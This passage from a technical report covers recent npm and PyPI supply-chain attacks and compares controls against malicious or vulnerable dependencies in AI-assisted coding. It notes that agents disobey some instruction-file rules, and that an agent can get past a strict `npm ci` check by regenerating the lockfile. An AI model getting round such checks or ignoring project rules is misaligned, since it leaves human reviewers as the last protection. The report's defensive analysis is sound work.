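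The malicious code ran during `npm install`, so anyone who installed an affected version had to assume the attackers had their credentials, even without ever starting the program. Skipping install scripts would have prevented this, as it would have with axios.

A lockfile from before May 11 excluded all 84 versions. Exact pins were less dependable because the attack hit many related packages at once. A developer who pinned one TanStack library could still have received a malicious version of another as a transitive dependency.

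It is less clear how long the danger lasted. devtake, a small developer-news site, says the files could still be downloaded for hours because npm's rules prevented the maintainers from withdrawing versions that other packages depended on.

Checking where the packages came from wouldn't have helped. *The Developer Is the New Perimeter* (Trent, 2026) reports that the attackers had broken into TanStack's automated release process, so the malicious versions carried valid signed records of how TanStack's own system had built them.

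Trent counts more than 170 npm packages and about 400 malicious versions in the wider campaign between late April and mid-May. Repeated attacks raise the risk for a project that keeps installing new versions. In the earlier example, the unlocked project with four daily builds had a 41% chance of installing a malicious release. If attackers compromised another of its packages for three hours on a different day, the chance of installing at least one of the two malicious releases would be 66%.

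In a later attack by the same family, on October 8, attackers published a malicious version of the software development kit for Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments for AI agents. npm 12, released three months earlier, would have skipped the release's `preinstall` hook by default, but npm 11 would have run it. Trent adds that automated scanners flagged the release within minutes and that the malware often did nothing on build servers. The number of installs on developers' own machines therefore mattered more in this attack than the number of daily builds.

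### LiteLLM and code that needs no hook

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. Both searched for passwords and other credentials, but their malicious code started in different ways.

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the package's proxy server, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so this version could attack a machine even if no program imported LiteLLM.

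PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the malware "ran on install", and FutureSearch says the same of 1.82.8. But pip is already running when it puts the new file in place, so the file takes effect the next time Python starts in that environment, which may be only seconds later. The package didn't need an install hook or a build step, and pip's option to refuse source distributions would not have blocked it.

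A package's version specifier for LiteLLM determined whether it accepted the malicious versions. FutureSearch checked the specifiers of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on LiteLLM.

| Specifier for LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Accepted a malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No version | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Lower bound only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Upper bound above 1.82 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
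| Upper bound below 1.82 | 74 | 3% | No |
| Exact pin on a safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

In all, 88% of the packages accepted the malicious versions. Many are presumably libraries, where version ranges are normal, so accepting those versions doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness. In the 3% protected by a low upper bound, developers may have set the limit for compatibility, without considering attacks.

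A lockfile made before the attack protected an application, whatever version range its manifest allowed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company's own Docker image for the proxy server was safe because it pinned its dependencies. A new installation of another package that used LiteLLM could still bring in the malicious version. FutureSearch discovered the attack this way, when a plugin in the AI code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug in the malware then crashed the machine, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says an engineer used Claude Code to help find the cause.

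The accounts disagree about how long the versions were available:

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figure is probably correct, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. It also received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, by which time both of the shorter windows would have closed. A team that checked its build logs for only the first 46 minutes after the upload could have missed an infection.

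PyPI estimated from download rates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were "unpinned" and took the latest release. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and they downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute during the attack. This is a rare measurement of what installers did rather than what manifests allowed. It suggests that lockfiles, pins or caches kept about half of installations on older versions, even though 88% of the dependent packages would have accepted the new ones. But the estimate counts downloads, and a single project that rebuilds many times a day can account for many of them.

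A loose specifier had also helped the attackers publish the malicious versions. LiteLLM's build system used a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say that a malicious release of Trivy ran in the build system and stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They also blame themselves for keeping long-lived credentials where every build step could read them.

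LiteLLM pinned many of its build tools after the attack, but on October 21 its release system published another malicious version, 1.107.0. The attackers had found a way in that pinning did not block. In the post announcing further changes, LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system had built and signed the release.

Shai-Hulud malware doesn't always use install hooks. On the day of the TanStack attack, attackers in the same campaign published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, with code that ran when a program imported the package.

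SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how a related worm, Miasma, added settings files to 121 code repositories. In some cases, the files could run malicious code when a developer opened the folder in an editor or started a coding agent there, usually after a prompt asking whether to trust the folder. These attacks didn't require a malicious package, so pinned versions, a lockfile and careful review of dependencies' hooks would not have stopped them.

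### Whether AI-written projects are hit more often

The incident reports don't show how often malicious releases reach AI-written projects. Nassri looked at which packages accepted the malicious axios release, Huntress counted computers, and PyPI and FutureSearch counted downloads. None of them recorded whether a person or an assistant had written the projects involved. Their accounts do show how a loose specifier or a missing lockfile can let in a malicious release. Calculating a rate for AI-written code would require knowing what share of the affected projects were AI-written, and what share of all projects that used the same packages were.

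The closest figures concern how often agents install packages. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports data collected from dozens of organizations by Bloom Security, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which says that an agent installs 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day and that developers' machines may run five or more agents. At that rate, five agents would install at most 180 packages a month. The article also doesn't say how many packages people install themselves, so it's unclear from the data whether agents have increased the total.

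Even without a measured rate, the five conditions suggest that vibe coding could add to the risk, most clearly through new projects. A new project has no earlier lockfile, so its first installation normally takes the latest versions its specifiers allow. Suppose a malicious release of a popular package is available for three hours. Somebody who starts one project a month with that package has about a 0.4% chance of starting it in those three hours. For somebody who starts one every day, the chance is 12.5%. If AI tools make people start many more projects, they will install more packages while malicious releases are available, even if each project is as careful as before.

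Even an unimportant project can expose a developer's files to a malicious release. An install hook has the same access to those files whether it came with a bank's website or with a prototype the developer deletes an hour later.

Agents may also install packages from scratch more often within a project. Some work in temporary containers that start empty each time, which adds little risk if the project has a committed lockfile and the agent uses a strict install command. Developers may also ask an agent to regenerate a program instead of repairing it. This can add more risk, because the new program may need packages that the old lockfile doesn't list. A container can limit the damage from a malicious release if it holds no valuable credentials.

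Some habits of AI models reduce the risk of installing a malicious release. When a model pins an old version from memory, the project won't install a malicious version released that morning. Writing a function instead of adding a package also gives attackers one fewer package to exploit.

Vibe coders who can't judge a dependency are at greater risk when an assistant suggests an obscure package or an invented name that somebody has since registered. Better judgment would have made little difference during the axios attack, because the name was correct, the package was famous and the malicious code was in a dependency that few people would have thought to look at. Experienced engineers at FutureSearch also installed the malicious LiteLLM release.

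Experience probably matters more after an attack. Microsoft told everyone who had installed the malicious axios versions to replace their passwords and access keys immediately. To act on that advice, people had to see the warning, know that their project used axios, and find out which version they had installed on March 31. Reinstalling the project the next day would have produced a clean copy with no sign of the attack. A user who had never opened `package.json`, and whose assistant had left no lockfile, would have had little information about whether they were affected.

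## Which controls reduce the exposure

Developers can add a control at almost every step between the prompt and the running program. They can put rules in the prompt, restrict what the model may write, check the manifest before an agent saves it, block some releases at installation, and scan the project in the build system. Registries can also limit what people publish. Researchers have tested only a few of these controls, usually one at a time and on a small part of the problem.

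### Warnings and vetted versions in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested three prompt changes in the import-comment format to see whether models would choose safer library versions. The first was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The second supplied a vetted version of each library. The third supplied the same versions plus descriptions of the library functions most relevant to the task.

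The researchers used PyPI's release data and a public vulnerability database to choose the vetted versions. For each library, they took the newest release with no known vulnerabilities. For the 8.67% of libraries with no such release, they took the one with the fewest known vulnerabilities.

The table shows the share of library versions with a known vulnerability.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid vulnerable versions | Given vetted versions |
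|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.51% | 38.39% | 9.98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.58% | 46.55% | 11.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.13% | 42.76% | 12.83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.76% | 40.90% | 19.34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.78% | 44.61% | 20.83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.35% | 40.39% | 12.13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.60% | 36.40% | 15.62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.85% | 32.23% | 22.17% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 45.42% | 45.05% | 15.02% |
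| Llama 4 Scout | 38.59% | 38.36% | 21.08% |

The warning alone barely helped. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by about two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse by eight points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Yet the warning did change some models' code. On the BigCodeBench tasks, it raised the share of programs that installed and passed a compatibility check from 16% to 38% for Claude and from 33% to 60% for Kimi K2.5. These models apparently switched to other, perhaps newer, versions without being able to identify the safe ones. For every model, at least 72% of the vulnerabilities were public before its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models may well have been trained on reports of the flaws but can't connect a version number to them.

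Supplying vetted versions worked much better. It also fixed many failed installations, and the share of BigCodeBench tasks that Claude passed rose from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4, which usually chose versions that installed, fell from 49% to 47%. Adding the function descriptions made little further difference.

Some vulnerable versions remained because some libraries have no clean release. But every model's rate was above 8.67%, so Wang and colleagues infer that the models also imported libraries that weren't on the list. That is plausible, but the 8.67% appears to count each library once. A popular library with no clean release would appear in many answers and could raise the rate by itself.

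The experiment covered version comments, not manifests, and did not test an instruction to put an upper bound on a range or to commit a lockfile. Somebody also has to compile the list of vetted versions and keep it current as people find new flaws. An agent could look up vetted versions itself, but the study did not include agents.

### Rules in project instruction files

Developers can write standing rules for coding agents in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found one or both files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. An estimated 72.6% of the repositories with such files had a rule about building, environments or delivery, which is where a rule about dependencies would probably fall. Security comes up less often, appearing in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files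 in a study cited by *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026).

The Open Source Security Foundation publishes sample text for these files (OpenSSF, 2025). The text tells assistants to prefer well-known libraries, "specify version ranges or exact versions", prefer the latest stable release, and avoid adding packages that may be malicious or hallucinated. This advice is based on expert opinion and the literature.

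An assistant that followed the rule on versions would stop writing bare names but could still write `>=1.0`. The sample text doesn't require a committed lockfile. Some of its other rules are hard to follow without registry access, because the model can't check which release is the latest or whether a package exists. The sample also includes an instruction to "run or simulate" security scanners. A simulated scan can draw only on the model's memory, and PinTrace suggests that this isn't enough to recognize a vulnerable version.

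Agents do not always obey such instruction files. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 6,541 commits by coding agents from 268 repositories with instruction files. With a model's help, they wrote scripts to check whether a commit follows a particular instruction. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will treat a rule such as "commit the lockfile".

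Naming a tool may work better than describing a goal. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used the tools named in an instruction file far more often than other tools. A rule such as "add packages with `uv add`" might therefore keep outdated versions from a model's training data out of a project. It would also produce specifiers with a lower bound and no upper bound, which is uv's default.

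Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, registered a protocol for more direct experiments on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They will vary the instruction file, the permission settings and the lists of allowed or blocked libraries, and record which packages the agents add and whether the agents tell the user. They will also compare preferences with outright prohibitions. The protocol is about which library an agent picks, so its results won't settle how to get agents to produce bounded versions or a lockfile.

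### Restricting names as the model writes

*PackMonitor* presents a program that makes invented package names impossible, rather than just less likely as a prompt can, at least in the `pip install` commands of a chat answer. The program follows the text as the model writes it. When the model starts such a command inside a code block, the program allows only package names from a fixed list, which held 706,618 names from PyPI in the tests.

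A model picks each token according to a set of probabilities. Suppose the list contains only `requests`, `redis` and `rich`, and the model has written "re". The model gives a 30% probability to a token that completes `requests`, 20% to one that completes `redis`, and 50% to one that leads to an invented name. PackMonitor sets the last probability to zero, and the other two rise proportionally, to 60% and 40%. The model can finish the name only when the name matches a complete entry on the list.

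The researchers tested this restriction on five open models from 2023 and 2024, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the main test, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and the restriction reduced that rate to zero for all five. Answers took 7% to 28% longer with the restriction. The paper gives the delay as no more than 0.3 seconds, but its table shows nearly 0.6 seconds for CodeLlama.

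Asking the models to check their own answers also reduced the rate of invented package names, but never to zero. Retraining DeepSeek-Coder on examples without invented names cut its rate from 16.1% to 2.7% on a different set of tasks, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left that score unchanged, as would be expected, because the test consists of writing short functions, which rarely need install commands.

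A rate of zero means only that every recommended package name exists. When the model is likely to produce an invented name, the program steers it to a real one, but the tests did not check whether the replacement suited the task. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with the restriction and 1,004 without it, so it wasn't simply leaving out doubtful packages.

An attacker can also get an invented name onto the list by registering it on PyPI and waiting for the next update. An old copy of the list would keep that package out, but it would also exclude every legitimate package published since the copy was made. A company could instead load a list of packages it has approved, which the program allows.

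PackMonitor does not check version numbers, and its tests did not cover requirements files, build files or coding agents. Only someone who controls how a model generates text can apply PackMonitor, so users of a commercial model would normally depend on the provider to do it.

### Checking a manifest before the agent saves it

Sharma and colleagues put their control one step later. Claude Code and OpenCode both let users run a program of their own before each action the agent takes. The researchers' program, YUL, uses this to inspect manifests:

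1. The agent decides it needs a package and tries to add it to the manifest.
2. YUL intercepts the change before it reaches the disk and extracts the dependencies.
3. YUL looks up the latest stable release of each dependency in the registry.
4. If a package doesn't exist, or its specifier excludes the latest release, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent what to correct.
5. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.
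6. Once every dependency passes, YUL lets the agent save the file.

In the researchers' example, an agent tries to save a `requirements.txt` that pins NumPy to 1.26.4, limits pandas to releases below 3 and lists a package that doesn't exist. YUL responds with instructions to use NumPy 2.5.4, change the pandas range to `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` and replace the nonexistent package with a real one. YUL also checks any version in an install command. It allows `npm install react` because a command without a version fetches the latest release.

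The researchers repeated their 60 tasks with YUL switched on, three times per agent. The table shows how many runs with an outdated specifier ended on the latest release after YUL intervened.

| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm | No outdated specifiers | No outdated specifiers |
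| Python | No outdated specifiers | No outdated specifiers |
| All | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

GitHub Actions and Maven account for 86 of the 96 cases. The high success rates don't cover npm or Python, where YUL had no outdated specifiers to correct.

Two of the five failures occurred because the model did not trust YUL's message. The newest version numbers were not in DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs it treated the message as a possible prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in text that a model reads. It usually accepted the message in the end, in one case after checking the official tags on GitHub. Opus never did this, probably because Claude Code tells the model to treat such messages as coming from the user. OpenCode passes them on as error messages with no named source.

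In two other runs, YUL missed a kind of Cargo entry that it can't read. In the remaining one, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. The paper says the design guarantees that agents never use outdated dependencies, but there were five exceptions in 96 cases.

The study recorded the version each run ended on but not whether the program still worked, and it gives no figures for the extra time or tokens. The evidence on invented package names is a single demonstration, in which the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, and YUL blocked the change.

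A more basic problem is that YUL treats the latest release as the safe one. It replaces movable tags with exact commits in GitHub Actions, but it accepts `pandas>=2`, so it does little about loose specifiers elsewhere. Preferring the latest release can also steer an agent towards a malicious one. During the March 31 attack on axios, YUL's rules would have blocked an agent from pinning 1.14.0 and recommended 1.14.1, the malicious release.

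A similar check by Bagmar and Saraf, which Sharma and colleagues describe, blocks `pip install` commands that name a misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable package, but does not require the latest release. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks its developers tried. It does not check manifests, so it would miss a bad version that an agent writes directly into one.

### Waiting before taking a new release

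A cooldown does the opposite of YUL and refuses releases younger than a set age. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now has one by default. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), Dependabot waits until a release has been on its registry for at least three days before opening a pull request. Projects can change the period or turn it off.

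The case for a three-day cooldown depends on how quickly people find malicious releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. Registries removed several of the malicious versions within hours, and GitHub argues that a cooldown could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases. The malicious axios and LiteLLM versions of March 2026 would have been among them. But widely reported attacks tend to involve popular packages, which many people watch. Malware in an obscure package, such as one registered under an invented name, may well remain available for longer than three days.

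Dependabot's default also covers only the pull requests that Dependabot opens, so an agent that runs `npm install axios` still gets the newest release. To cover agents, the cooldown has to apply at installation. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) gives a setting for pip 26.1 and later, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`, that excludes anything uploaded in the past three days. npm can ignore releases published after a chosen date, which has the same effect if somebody keeps moving the date forward.

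In the earlier example of four daily builds without a lockfile, a three-day cooldown on every build would cut the 41% chance of installing the malicious release to zero, as long as the registry removed the release within those three days.

Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes. If maintainers publish a repair for a serious flaw on Monday morning, a three-day limit in pip keeps new installations on the flawed version until Thursday unless somebody makes an exception, and attackers may already be using the flaw. Dependabot avoids most of this delay because its security updates skip the cooldown. Those updates presumably depend on a published advisory, though, so a fix that maintainers release without announcing it would wait with the ordinary updates.

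GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. In each case, the three-day wait may end before anyone notices the problem.

If a project used YUL together with pip's cooldown, YUL could require a release that was still too new for pip to install. YUL could instead compare each specifier with the newest release that is at least three days old, but Sharma and colleagues did not try this.

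### Strict installs and scans

With strict installs, such as `npm ci` or `uv run --locked`, new releases pose a risk only when somebody creates or updates the lockfile, and a cooldown can guard against it then.

In Python, the lockfile should also contain hashes. *Defense in Depth* (2026), a guide to Python supply-chain security, recommends generating the hashes with `uv lock` or `uv pip compile --generate-hashes`. Trent recommends pip's hash-checking mode and, where practical, refusing source distributions. For npm 12, Trent warns against keeping the older setting `ignore-scripts=true`, because it can make npm ignore the project's list of approved hooks.

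An agent can unintentionally bypass the check that a strict install provides. If `npm ci` rejects an outdated lockfile, the agent can update the file with `npm install`, and the build server will then accept it. After that, human review of the change is the only remaining protection.

*package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) suggests intervening earlier, by logging every package an agent installs and pausing the task for human approval if a version differs from the lockfile. In its example, an alert should go off if an agent installs a cryptography package while fixing a web page's styling. The approval step helps only if a person considers the request, which didn't happen with the automatic approvals in Shan's audit.

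A lockfile also preserves old flaws, so it needs a vulnerability scan alongside it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, advises teams to fail builds on known vulnerabilities and to check AI-suggested versions against public databases. *Defense in Depth* recommends the scanner pip-audit for Python. Such a scan would catch the flaw in requests 2.31.0 but miss a malicious release that nobody had reported yet.

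A rule that fails the build on any known vulnerability can also be too strict. For the PinTrace libraries with no clean release, no version would pass, so the team would have to make an exception or drop the library. Scans in the build system also miss projects without one, including many vibe-coded projects. VibeGuard instead runs its checks just before publication, which is too late for a developer who has already installed the packages.

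### PyPI's limit on old releases

One version of a Python package can consist of several files, typically wheels for different systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, maintainers, or anyone who stole their credentials, could add files to a release years after it was published. A project that pinned the version without hashes might have installed an attacker's file, even if it had been using that version for years.

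PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Its staff know of no attack that added files to an old release. They began discussing the change in January 2024 and took it up again after the LiteLLM attack in March 2026.

The discussion had stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new versions of Python. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* includes a broader count, covering roughly a year, of 1,295 projects that had added any file that late. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead. In the same thread, a maintainer reported that the rule had broken a nightly rehearsal on TestPyPI, PyPI's practice site.

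PyPI's rule against adding files to a release after 14 days has a narrow benefit. It doesn't stop attackers from publishing new versions, as those behind the LiteLLM releases did. Lockfiles with hashes already blocked files added later, so the rule mainly helps projects that pin versions without hashes. A release can also pass Dependabot's three-day wait and still accept new files for another 11 days. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet because it has not formally defined when a release is closed.

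### The controls side by side

Nobody has tested these controls together on real projects, so the table lists each one separately. "Tested" means researchers measured the effect. "By design" means the effect follows from how the control works, but researchers haven't measured its size. "Evidence missing" means the control might help, but no study here shows whether it does. A dash means the control doesn't address the problem.

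| Control | Invented names | Known-vulnerable versions | Malicious releases | Install hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: warning about vulnerable versions | – | Tested: little change, worse for one model | – | – |
| Prompt: vetted versions | Evidence missing | Tested: vulnerable share fell from 33–46% to 10–22% | Evidence missing | – |
| Prompt: rules in instruction files | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing |
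| While writing: PackMonitor | Tested: none left in `pip install` commands | – | – | – |
| Saving the manifest: YUL | By design; one demonstration | Evidence missing: tests counted outdated versions only | By design, can recommend a new malicious release | – |
| Installation: cooldown | By design, blocks newly registered names for a few days | By design, delays fixes | By design, blocks releases that registries remove in time | By design, blocks hooks in refused releases |
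| Installation: human approval of agents' choices | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing |
| Installation: npm 12's default | By design, skips the package's hooks | – | By design, stops code in hooks but not imported code | By design; evidence missing on whether anyone reads hooks before approving them |
| Installation or build system: strict lockfile install | By design, blocks names absent from the lockfile | By design, keeps flawed versions in place | By design, blocks releases newer than the lockfile | By design, blocks hooks in unlisted releases only |
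| Build system: vulnerability scan | – | By design, finds published flaws | By design, only after somebody reports them | – |
| Publication: PyPI's 14-day limit | – | – | By design, stops files added to old releases | – |
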